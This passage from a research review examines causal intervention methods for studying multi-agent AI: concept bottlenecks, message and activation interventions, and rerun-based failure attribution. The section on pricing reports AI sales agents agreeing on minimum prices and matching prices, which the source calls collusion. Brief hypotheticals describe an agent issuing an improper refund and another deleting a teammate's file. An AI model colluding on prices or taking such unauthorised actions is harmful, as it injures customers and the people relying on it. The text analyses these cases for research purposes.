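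Grupen then trained new agents without orientation among their concepts. These relied mainly on whether their teammate was holding soup. Grupen treats this as evidence that trained teams depend on narrow conventions, which may be one reason they often play badly with unfamiliar partners. The retraining also shows that the game does not require agents to track orientation. It cannot show what the original agents would have relied on without orientation, because the new agents learned their strategy from scratch.

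### Teamwork that the test can miss

If a team's reward survives when the agents' estimates of their teammates are overwritten, the thesis infers that the agents are not explicitly coordinating. Explicit coordination means that agents directly use signals from each other. A team can also coordinate through fixed roles, which this test does not rule out.

Suppose one cook always brings tomatoes to the pot and the other always waits beside it with a dish. The second cook needs to know whether the soup is ready, but not where its partner is. Overwriting its estimates about the partner would cost nothing, although neither agent could produce the soup alone in that way. Removing an agent would expose the difference:

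| Type of pair | Teammate estimates overwritten | One agent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Each cooks separately | No loss | Loses that agent's soups |
| Fixed roles, linked by the pot | No loss | Loses all the soups |
| Roles that adjust to the partner | Large loss | Large loss |

There is evidence that fixed plans can work well in trained teams. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, extracted patterns of joint action from records of trained agents and turned them into instructions about what to do and when. Teams that followed these instructions won 93.2% of games, compared with 93.7% for the original agents. An agent can therefore contribute to teamwork by following a fixed plan, without estimating anything about its teammates. But the similar win rates don't show that the original agents followed such a plan, since they could have chosen the same actions by watching one another.

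When two concepts are redundant, changing only one can also hide an agent's dependence on them. For example, an agent might clear a path when it estimates that its teammate is either holding soup or facing the delivery counter. If the two usually occur together, overwriting one estimate with "no" changes little because the agent still moves in response to the other. A team that normally earns 100 points might still earn 100 after either change alone but only 40 after both, so testing each concept separately would make both look irrelevant.

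Overwriting all the teammate concepts together avoids this problem within that group, so the kitchen tests for whole teams are more reliable than the tests of single concepts. The finding about orientation means that the other teammate concepts were not needed while orientation remained available. Some could still matter in combination. Testing pairs of concepts would help, but 12 concepts already form 66 pairs.

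A drop in reward can also be misleading as evidence of cooperation. Two cooks working independently in a narrow kitchen might use each other's positions only to avoid collisions. If one cook's estimate of the other's position is wrong, they could bump into each other and earn less. Setting a position to zero can also give the agent false information instead of removing information, because zero may correspond to a particular place or direction.

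### Finding lazy agents

Grupen used a similar test to find agents that contribute little, this time altering an agent's estimates about itself, such as its position and orientation. If the team's reward stayed the same, Grupen classed the agent as lazy.

The results matched the recordings of three cooking teams. In the first team, both agents were productive, and overwriting either agent's estimates about itself caused a large loss. In the second, one agent never moved, and overwriting its estimates had no effect. In the third, only one agent was productive but the two shared a workspace, and overwriting caused a small loss. Grupen used the size of the loss to measure the "degree of laziness".

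The small loss could also occur because an unproductive agent that loses track of its position wanders into its partner's path. Suppose the productive agent earns 100 points when its partner stays out of the way, but only 90 when the confused partner blocks it. The test would count the 10-point difference as the partner's contribution, although the partner had contributed nothing.

Replacing the agent with one that stands still in a harmless place would give a better measure of its contribution. Comparing that result with the concept test would also separate how much the agent adds from how much damage it can do when it is wrong about itself.

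### Roles in Capture the Flag

The same approach can identify different jobs within a team. In Capture the Flag, two red agents play against two blue ones. A team earns 1 point for bringing the opposing flag home, and agents earn 0.01 for smaller actions such as picking up the flag or hitting an opponent who carries it. Grupen overwrote the red agents' concepts at intervals during training to see how their strategy developed.

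The red team was losing at checkpoint 45 but winning by checkpoint 55. At that point, the two red agents depended on different information:

| Concept overwritten | Red agent R1 | Red agent R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own orientation | Loss | Loss |
| Orientation of other agents | Loss for one blue agent only | Loss for every agent |
| Position of the red flag | Loss | Loss |
| Position of the blue flag | No loss | Loss |

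R1 seemed to be defending the red flag against one attacker, while R2 seemed to be travelling between the bases to capture the blue flag. A recording supported both interpretations. R1 stayed near its base and fended off a blue attacker, and R2 took the blue flag home past both opponents.

The recording is useful because it provides evidence other than reward. But it covers one stage of one training run, and Grupen already had the intervention results when interpreting it. A stricter check would be to have people who had not seen those results label the roles in recordings from many runs.

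The method also could not detect any effect early in training, because the reward was zero whether or not Grupen changed any concepts. Agents might already have been developing roles without scoring. Measuring each agent's distance to each flag, or its time near each base, could detect a change in behaviour before it affected the score.

### A graph of similar failures

With many agents and concepts, the number of results becomes hard to read. Grupen therefore built graphs that connect interventions with related outcomes. Each intervention gets a row of numbers, such as the average reward each agent earned while it was in force. A method called Lasso regression then tries to reproduce each row from a weighted combination of the others:

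minimise ‖xᵢ − Σₖ βₖxₖ‖² + α Σₖ |βₖ|

Here xᵢ is one row, xₖ is another and βₖ is the weight on xₖ. The penalty α removes weak connections by pushing their weights to zero. The graph has an edge between two interventions if either one's row has a non-zero weight in reproducing the other's.

The thesis illustrates this with a small game. Two agents each choose between a red and a blue lever, and the colour of the wall shows which is correct. Agent 1 chooses first. Each agent earns 1 point for choosing the correct lever. If both are right, Agent 1 enters a room with K doors and earns another point for choosing the correct one, which is marked with a gold star.

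Agent 1 has one concept for the correct lever and another for the correct door, while Agent 2 has only a lever concept. Suppose that overwriting a concept makes the corresponding choice random. With two doors, the expected payoffs are as follows:

- With no intervention, Agent 1 earns 1 + 1 = 2 and Agent 2 earns 1.
- If Agent 1's lever choice is random, it earns 0.5 from the lever. It reaches the doors half the time and then chooses correctly, which adds 0.5. Its total is 1, and Agent 2 still earns 1.
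- If Agent 1's door choice is random, it earns 1 from the lever and 0.5 from the door, or 1.5 in total. Agent 2 earns 1.
- If Agent 2's lever choice is random, Agent 2 earns 0.5. Agent 1 earns 1 from its own lever but reaches the doors only half the time, so it earns 1.5 in total.

Four doors change only the result for a random door choice, because Agent 1 then picks correctly a quarter of the time:

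| Concept overwritten | Agent 1, two doors | Agent 1, four doors | Agent 2, either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1's lever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1's door | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Agent 2's lever | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For two doors, the thesis reports a strong edge in both directions between Agent 1's door concept and Agent 2's lever concept. Agent 1's lever concept has no edge to either. Subtracting each row's average before the regression gives the same pattern. The row for Agent 1's door becomes (0.25, −0.25), and the row for Agent 2's lever becomes (0.5, −0.5), exactly twice as large. The row for Agent 1's lever becomes (0, 0), so it cannot help to reproduce either of the other rows.

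With four doors, the door row shrinks to (0.125, −0.125). When the regression reproduces the door row from Agent 2's lever row, the weight is

β = 1/K − α

as long as this is above zero. With a penalty of 0.3, the weight is 0.2 for two doors and zero for four. The regression in the other direction also gives zero for four doors, so the edge disappears.

Yet Agent 1 depends on Agent 2 equally in both games. Making Agent 2's lever choice random lowers Agent 1's score by half a point, whether there are two doors or four. The edge disappeared because the two interventions no longer had similar enough outcomes.

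The direction of an edge is no better as a guide to causes. The two-door graph connects the concepts in both directions, but making Agent 1's door choice random does not lower Agent 2's score. Agent 1's lever concept has no edge to another concept, yet overwriting it has the largest effect on Agent 1, a loss of 1 point.

The thesis infers from the edge that Agent 1's door choice relies heavily on Agent 2's lever choice. Agent 1 can reach the doors only if Agent 2 chooses correctly, but that follows from the rules and the payoffs under each intervention. The graph only groups interventions with similar results. It can help a researcher decide which results to examine, and the payoffs can then show who affects whom.

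### A hidden dependence in Clean Up

Grupen applied the graphs to Clean Up, a game in which agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, but cleaning it earns only 0.01 points. Some agents can therefore eat apples and leave the cleaning to others.

In the raw results, Agents 1 and 2 appeared to work together. Their rewards rose and fell together across interventions, and some interventions made both agents stand idle more often and brought them closer together. These results would make sense if the agents were coordinating their movements and failed when they lost track of each other.

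The graph of rewards had a strong edge between two of Agent 1's concepts, the position of the nearest pollution and the orientation of Agent 4. It had no edges connecting Agent 1's concepts about Agent 2 with Agent 2's concepts about Agent 1. The strong edge also appeared when Grupen built graphs from idle time and from the distances between agents.

In a recording, Agent 4 regularly left the orchard to clean the river, and apples then grew in the area it had left. Agent 1 used its estimates of the pollution and of Agent 4's orientation to decide when to move in and eat them. When Grupen overwrote either estimate, Agent 1 stopped behaving normally and collided with Agent 2. This suggests that Agents 1 and 2 both did worse because they collided, even though neither relied on information about the other.

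This explanation is plausible and more informative than the correlation between their rewards, but only part of it came from the graph. The edge showed that overwriting either of two concepts in Agent 1 produced similar outcomes, while Agent 4's role and the collision were identified by watching the game. The lack of an edge between Agents 1 and 2 is weak evidence that they ignored each other, because the lever game shows that a real dependence can produce no edge.

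Further experiments could test the chain directly. The researcher could overwrite Agent 1's pollution estimate again but keep Agent 1 out of Agent 2's path. If Agent 2's reward recovered, the collision would explain its loss. Preventing Agent 4 from cleaning, without changing any agent's concepts, would show how much Agent 1 depended on that cleaning.

### Correcting concepts instead of corrupting them

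Researchers can also intervene to repair an agent's estimates. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues did this in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers tried to reach a goal, and the defenders tried to tag them to stop them. The defenders learned in simulation, then two of them played against two attackers on a real floor.

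The "hard" version of their policy acted only on concepts: the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, whether an attacker was close enough to tag, and each attacker's relative orientation and distance. The "soft" version left out orientation and distance but added a residual layer, which carried other information that the researchers could not correct. At every step, a program with access to the true values replaced wrong concept estimates.

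| Version and setting | Win rate with own estimates | Win rate with corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, simulation | 83% | 84% |
| Hard, real robots | 25% | 95% |
| Soft, simulation | 51% | 55% |
| Soft, real robots | 10% | 0% |

Correcting the hard version's concepts nearly removed the damage caused by moving from simulation to the real floor, so its decisions still worked when its estimates were right. Correcting the soft version's concepts did not help, probably because it had no orientation and distance concepts to correct and errors could remain in its residual layer. The soft version's fall from 10% to zero was a difference of only two games in 20, which is not good evidence that the corrections made it worse.

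*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes between replacing a concept prediction with the truth and fixing it at a constant. Researchers can fix it at a constant to estimate the concept's average causal effect. Replacing it with the truth shows whether errors in the concept are causing failures, but reveals little about how much the agent relies on a concept that is already accurate.

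In the simulated tag experiment, the hard version won 84% of games whether or not the program corrected its estimates of orientation and distance. The corrections made no difference because the original estimates were already good. The two concepts still mattered, since a version that Zabounidis and colleagues trained without them won only 23%.

On the real robots, where those estimates were poor, correcting only orientation and distance raised the win rate from 25% to 80%. When only the other three concepts were corrected, the win rate was 20%. The corrections that matter can therefore differ greatly for the same policy, depending on where its estimates fail.

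Zabounidis and colleagues also forced concepts to chosen values in simulation. When they set the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right", the defenders moved towards that side. When they set a defender's concepts to indicate that an attacker was in range, it tried to tag far more often. Forcing both defenders to pursue the same attacker reduced their win rate over 1,000 games. This test helps with the problem of fixed roles because it changes the division of labour instead of the agents' knowledge of each other.

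A policy without concepts won 35% of the games on real robots, more than the hard version did before correction. Its robots drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever their opponents did. This is another reason not to assume that a useful agent responds to its surroundings. Removing information about the opponents would probably not have changed these robots' win rate, but the team would not have won those games without the robots.

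### Concepts that nobody has labelled

These studies from 2022 and 2023 relied on concepts that people had chosen in advance, whose true values came from a simulator or a tracking system. Grupen's thesis left automatic concept learning to future work. Several later methods try to learn the concepts automatically, or place them in a different part of the system.

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put a bottleneck of learned concepts in the function that estimates the value of the whole team's actions. They describe how an expert could correct a concept, for example by changing its estimated probability from 0.1 to 1. They show how the concepts cluster and how active they are during a game, but do not measure the effect of such a correction.

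The bottleneck is in the team's value function, which guides training in this type of system. After training, each agent chooses its actions from its own local values, so changing a concept in the team function would alter the estimated value of a situation but not what the agents do in it. To learn how the change affects behaviour, a researcher would have to retrain the agents with the altered concept.

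Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, build learned concepts into each agent's decision-making, so changing a concept can change how the agent acts. The agents learn these concepts without human labels, partly by using them to reconstruct their observations. To interpret a concept, the researchers look for the parts of the observation it helps to reconstruct. In one StarCraft game, for example, they associated Concept 9 with a particular enemy unit. Researchers need to check such labels for each training run, because Concept 9 may not represent the same unit in another.

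The method also uses learned weights between the agents' concepts to calculate how much each agent depends on each teammate. In the same game, Agent 1's scores for its two teammates were almost equal at first, at 0.502 and 0.498. Its score for Agent 3 later rose to 0.541, when Agent 3 chased an enemy and Agent 1 supported it from a distance. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents prioritise tactical roles over physical distance.

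The change is small, and the score is itself an observation of the network, so a high weight does not show that Agent 1 would act differently if the information about Agent 3 changed. Overwriting that information and letting the game continue would test this. But all the agents' concepts feed into a shared summary that affects how each agent weighs its own, so changing one agent's concept would probably alter its teammates' decisions at once, before they have seen it act. In Grupen's cooking teams, each agent had a separate bottleneck, so a teammate could respond only to the resulting behaviour.

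Ranking an agent's concepts by how often they appear in its records can put a less important concept first. *Prism* (2026) tested a single agent that won every game against the Go program GnuGo. Its most common concept was active in 33% of positions. Replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random legal ones lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for a concept active in only 15.4% of positions lowered it by 48.2 points.

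## What is learned by changing messages or internal activity during a run?

Changing a message during a run shows whether other agents use it, and changing a network's internal activity shows whether an agent's behaviour depends on that activity. Researchers can measure the effect on the next action alone, or let the run continue and measure the effect on the group's later behaviour. The two results can differ widely, because later decisions depend on a history that includes the altered action.

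These tests also work on agents without a concept bottleneck. Such agents have no named estimates to overwrite, but a researcher can still replace the messages they send one another or edit the internal activity of their networks.

### Messages that nobody uses

By 2019, many researchers were training agents that could send each other messages. Most papers showed that messaging raised the agents' reward, and some then looked for links between messages and situations. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, showed that such links can appear even when no agent uses the messages.

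Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening, a separate property, means that at least one message changes another agent's behaviour compared with an empty message.

In their experiment, two agents each chose an action, and a table gave each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents saw them. Before acting, the agents exchanged symbols that had no fixed meaning and carried no payoff penalty. The researchers measured signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, using the formula given earlier for the pursuers.

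| Training set-up | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead of the real messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

When random symbols replaced every message before delivery, agents signalled just as strongly and earned about the same reward, although they had nothing to gain from signalling. They signalled because the same network layers fed both the action and message outputs, and those layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for. Any message output attached to them, even an untrained one, tended to vary with the action. Most of the signalling disappeared when separate networks produced the actions and messages.

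To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. The researcher holds one game fixed, gives the listener each possible message in turn and records how its action probabilities change:

CIC = average over games of Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | o, m) log [ p(a | o, m) / p(a | o) ]

Here m is a message, a is the listener's action, o is everything else the listener observes, and p(a | o) is the listener's average behaviour across messages. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The published averages, such as 1.408 for two actions, look large only because the paper's scale starts at the logarithm of the number of messages (1.386 here) instead of zero.

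The calculation has to be done separately for each game, because pooling games can hide the fact that an agent is listening. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always picks the best response. If the best response to "left" is left in half the games and right in the other half, the pooled record shows no link between message and response, even though every response depends on the message.

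Silencing a trained team is a less reliable test, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as a message of all zeros, even if the team's usual messages contain nothing useful. To find out how much a channel helps, Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without it, which shows whether agents can learn to manage without messages. Swapping one familiar message for another is a better test of whether agents that already have a channel are using it.

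### Influence calculated from the agents' policies

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar calculation as a reward. At each step, their program asked how differently the other agents would have behaved if one agent had acted differently. Agent k's influence is

cₖ = Σⱼ KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σ_ã p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ) )

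where aₖ is what agent k did, ã runs over what it could have done, and sⱼ is what agent j observes. The formula compares agent j's response to the real action with its average response to all the actions that k might have taken.

One agent that received this reward in the game Clean Up moved only when it was chasing an apple, so its movement told a neighbour that an apple was nearby. Suppose it moves in a quarter of the steps. The neighbour heads upwards with probability 0.9 when it sees movement and 0.1 when it sees none, which averages 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The influence of each action, in bits, is:

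- Moving: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.7) = 1.15
- Standing still: 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) = 0.17

Moving has much more influence because it shifts the neighbour further from its usual behaviour. The average influence, weighted by how often each action occurs, is 0.41 bits, which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that situation.

This number can be interpreted causally only if the program puts the altered action into the listener's actual policy and holds fixed everything else the policy uses, including its memory of earlier steps. The influencer must also act first, because otherwise its choice might depend on the listener's.

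The same formula cannot be interpreted this way when a researcher calculates it from frequencies in a log, because those frequencies can reflect a common cause, as with the two pricing agents.

Jaques and colleagues also built a version in which each agent learns to predict the other agents' actions from their past behaviour and uses those predictions to estimate its influence on them. These estimates are only as accurate as the predictions, which may be poor for actions the agent has rarely taken.

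### One reply or the whole game

A one-step test changes a message or an agent's internal activity and measures the next decision. In a closed-loop intervention, the agents keep acting and reacting after the change, so later events can change too.

In a hypothetical game, two agents choose A or B in each of ten rounds. Both normally play A, and agent 2 always copies agent 1's previous move. A researcher forces agent 1 to play B in round 3, so agent 2 plays B in round 4. If agent 1 also copies its partner, it plays B in round 5, agent 2 follows in round 6, and the pattern continues through round 10, producing eight Bs in total. If agent 1 instead returns to A whatever its partner does, only two Bs occur. A test that measures only agent 2's next reply gives the same result in both cases.

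### Cheap talk in four games

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used both kinds of test in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Cheap talk means messages that are free to send and not binding. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games: Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt or Harmony. Across these games, the players' interests range from strongly conflicting to closely aligned. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B or Gemma 2 9B, and the prompts presented each game in six ways, for example as business or diplomacy. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent one short sentence before every choice.

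The researchers measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. On average, messages reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. They reliably reduced it in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and reliably increased it in five. The reduction was 83.2 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, but only 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents changed their action at every opportunity.

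Since the pairs were separate, this is good evidence that adding a message phase changes play. It doesn't show why, because agents with messages also had several extra paragraphs of instructions, and their games soon developed different histories.

To isolate the latest message, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 recorded decisions. They kept the history fixed, varied only the text shown just before the choice and read the model's probability of choosing A. If that probability is p in one round and q in the next, the chance that the two choices differ is

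E = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The table shows how far each text reduced this expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message.

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
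| Agent's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, both the content of a message and its apparent source affected switching. The partner's real message reduced switching by 21.1 points more than unrelated text with the same label. The partner's words had only a third of their effect when the prompt attributed them to the agent itself. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" reduced switching by 7.4 points, so comparing the partner's message with no message would have overstated the effect of what the partner said.

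Granite's results show that a one-step test can miss much of the effect of messages. The partner's latest message had no clear effect, although messages reduced switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the effect builds up through earlier messages and actions. The replayed histories came from games with messages, so deleting the latest message did not remove the influence of earlier ones.

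The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done. In another replay, the researchers set the partner's last action to A or B and compared a selfish message with a cooperative one. For Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 points after A but lowered it by 24.3 points after B. Averaging the two would give a reduction of 6.2 points and hide the fact that the effects were in opposite directions.

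### Removing a direction from the network

Ablation means removing or blanking one component to see what depends on it. Lorè and colleagues applied it to Qwen and Falcon in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At each tested layer, they averaged the network's internal activity after cooperative messages and after selfish ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction d. Whenever an agent chose an action, the program removed the part of its activity h that lay along that direction:

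h′ = h − (h · d) d

The agents still wrote messages normally and played all ten rounds. For each layer, the researchers compared 60 altered games with 60 unaltered ones that had the same framing and random seed. Altering Qwen's layer 22 raised switching from 6% to 70%, and altering Falcon's layer 20 raised it by 58 percentage points.

They also ran a one-step test, in which they added the direction to the network's activity on 150 recorded prompts without messages. They measured how strongly this moved the model's preference towards A, compared with adding a random direction of the same size. For Qwen's later layers, the two tests gave different rankings:

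| Layer | One-step shift towards A | Change in switching over whole games |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.099 | +1.6 points |
| 20 | 0.098 | +9.9 points |
| 22 | 0.209 | +64.0 points |
| 24 | 0.162 | +36.5 points |
| 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 points |
| 28 | 0.121 | +7.6 points |

Only the changes at layers 20, 22 and 24 remained statistically significant after correction for testing 14 layers. Layer 26 had a larger one-step effect than layer 20, but removing its direction had no clear effect on whole games.

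Feedback between the agents may explain the mismatch, but the tests also differed in other ways. One test added the direction to prompts without messages, while the other removed it in games with messages. Removing the direction in the same way on fixed histories would show how much of the difference comes from feedback.

Lorè and colleagues did not test removing random directions, so they cannot say that this direction matters more than others. The altered Qwen agents still made confident choices at layer 22, which suggests that the ablation did not simply make them act at random. It is also unclear what the direction represents. Cooperative and selfish messages recommend different actions, so it may represent a leaning towards A or B rather than the message's meaning.

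### Prices without a private channel

Researchers can also change who can talk to whom. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny, using a public board that listed their prices.

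This contrast shows that agents don't need private messages to match prices. It doesn't show that the messages have no effect, because prices may have been higher when agents could talk. Anthropic describes the behaviour without direct channels as collusion but does not report the price level. In the textbook version of this game, sellers with equal costs who compete fully also end up with equal prices, because they undercut each other until the price reaches cost. Matching prices are therefore not evidence of collusion on their own, but prices well above wholesale would be.

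The agents may have copied prices from the board, or similar agents with equal costs may have arrived at the same price separately. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave a branch of the code the same name. A researcher could test the board's influence by showing one seller a false price on it during a run. If that seller moved its own price towards the false one, the board would be affecting its choices. Letting the market continue would then show whether the change spread.

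### Facts split across a group

Anthropic also tested whether groups can combine what their members know. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and voted. For comparison, a single agent received all the facts and decided alone.

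Over 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group chose the better option about 85% of the time when the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, and 17–36% of the time with the other models. The lone agent chose it nearly 100% of the time. The group and single-agent versions contained the same facts, so the gap can't come from missing information or from an inability to weigh the facts.

The lower scores may reflect tied votes as well as groups that agreed on the wrong option. If four voters each flipped a coin, a majority would choose the better option in only 5 of 16 cases (31%), because votes can tie. The share of ties would help distinguish misled groups from divided ones.

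The contrast also doesn't show where the group process fails. An agent may keep its private fact to itself, or the others may hear it and give it too little weight. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could insert every private fact into the discussion automatically. If accuracy rose to nearly 100%, the main problem would be that agents hadn't shared their facts. Giving all four agents every fact from the start would show whether discussion and voting cause errors of their own.

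### Rerunning a failure from a changed step

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, a researcher can return to an earlier step, change it and let the agents continue. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Its program works forward from the first step, using a language model to correct the action at each step and rerunning everything that follows. It stops at the first correction that leads to success and attributes the failure to the agent that acted at that step.

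Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for intervening in the run. Zhang and colleagues report that leading reasoning models generally identify the step that caused a failure less than 10% of the time on Who&When, a set of 127 failures with human labels. They trained a small model on their reruns and on successful runs with planted errors, and it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18%.

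In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some of the low accuracy comes from the labels. They reviewed 29 of the cases and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Many of the uncertain runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, two agents were both responsible for the failure. In one of these, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one.

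Ma and colleagues therefore tested each suspected error instead of trying to match a label. Their program, DoVer, divides a failed run into separate attempts and uses a language model to suggest what went wrong in each. It then edits the coordinator's plan or message at the point of the suspected error and reruns the task from there three times. A suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns but make little progress.

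| Tasks | Attempts edited | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Many results were inconclusive because the agents did not or could not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the coordinator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

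### When reruns differ by chance

Language-model agents usually make some choices at random, so a rerun may succeed without any correction. If an unedited rerun has a 30% chance of success, an edit with no effect would pass the two-out-of-three rule 22% of the time. This matters most for easy tasks. With DoVer's edits, 49% of reruns of failed maths problems succeeded, but the same agents had originally solved 91% of the full set, so some of the failures were probably bad luck. Rerunning the failed problems from the same steps without edits would show how many.

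Rules that require only one success are even more likely to mistake a chance success for evidence of a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one leads to success. If each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding anyway, trying five replacements will lead it to count a harmless step as a cause 41% of the time. The search in *AgenTracer* has a related problem because it stops at the first success. With the same 10% chance, it would stop too early in 65% of runs whose real error came after ten harmless steps.

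Planting errors gives more reliable labels, but it does not prove that the planted error caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by adding one error to a successful run and keeping the cases that then failed. Some of those runs might have failed on a second try without the error, so unedited reruns are needed here too.

It is better to repeat each rerun many times and compare probabilities. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) samples one decision again from the same model, lets the run continue and estimates how often the run then fails. Because sampling an early decision again also changes how all the later ones are drawn, a harmless step can look important.

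For example, a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides to give an improper refund and then issues it. Suppose the agent makes this wrong decision 40% of the time. Reruns from either the lookup or the decision then fail 40% of the time, but reruns from the final step always fail because the decision has already been made. Shah blames the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome, which here is the decision. The step blamed can depend on the number of reruns, because a small effect at a later step may become clear only with more of them.

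Some failures occur only when two agents both make errors, such as when one sends a wrong figure and the other doesn't check it. Correcting either error prevents the failure, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the blame using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case with two equally responsible steps and one harmless step, the method gave the responsible steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the harmless step about zero. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases of this kind.

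If either of two errors is enough to cause a failure, correcting only one will not prevent it, so DoVer could classify a real error as refuted.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used repeated restarts to check the mistakes that language-model judges had marked in failed software tasks. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. These steps may still contain real mistakes, since the agent might have been able to recover from them or might already have been certain to fail. The judges named the decisive step in only 7 of their 188 answers.

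*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method for teams of agents. C3 fixes the shared history just before one agent's decision, samples alternative messages or actions for that agent, and measures whether the team succeeds. This connects the one-step and closed-loop questions because C3 changes a single message or action but measures the whole team's result.

### Returning to the same starting point

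A rerun also has to restart from the original run's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added variation. Although the restored data matched the saved data exactly, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time.

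The saved data omitted the current position in the random-number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched. Copies restored from the same saved state had agreed with one another even before the fix, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The final task score never changed, so it would not have revealed the problem either. They did not measure whether such differences affect agents that run on a language model.

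Editing the transcript does not undo what an agent has already done. If an agent deleted a file that its teammate needed, a researcher can replace the deletion in the transcript with a harmless step, but the file will still be missing. If the researcher continues the run from there, they measure how the edited transcript affects the teammate while the file is missing. To measure the full effect of the deletion, they have to restart the run from a point before the deletion.

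## How much control can be gained before the system is no longer the one in question?

Researchers can alter a system a great deal and still learn whether a behaviour is possible or what produces it. To learn how often it occurs in ordinary use, they need a close match to the baseline system. They can weaken that match by rebuilding the agents, pushing them into states they would never otherwise reach, simplifying their surroundings, or using a treatment that changes more than intended.

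### Rebuilding the agents

Concept bottleneck policies let a researcher overwrite one named estimate at a time, but few agents in use are designed this way. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen measured how much the design reduced reward. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ, the weight on errors in the concept estimates, and compared them with agents that had the same network structure but no training on concepts.

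With λ at 0.5 or below, the two kinds of agent earned about the same reward. Above 0.75 the concept agents earned less, and at 5 and above their reward fell to zero everywhere except in the basic kitchen. When λ is large, the concept errors dominate each training step, so the agents hardly learn to cook.

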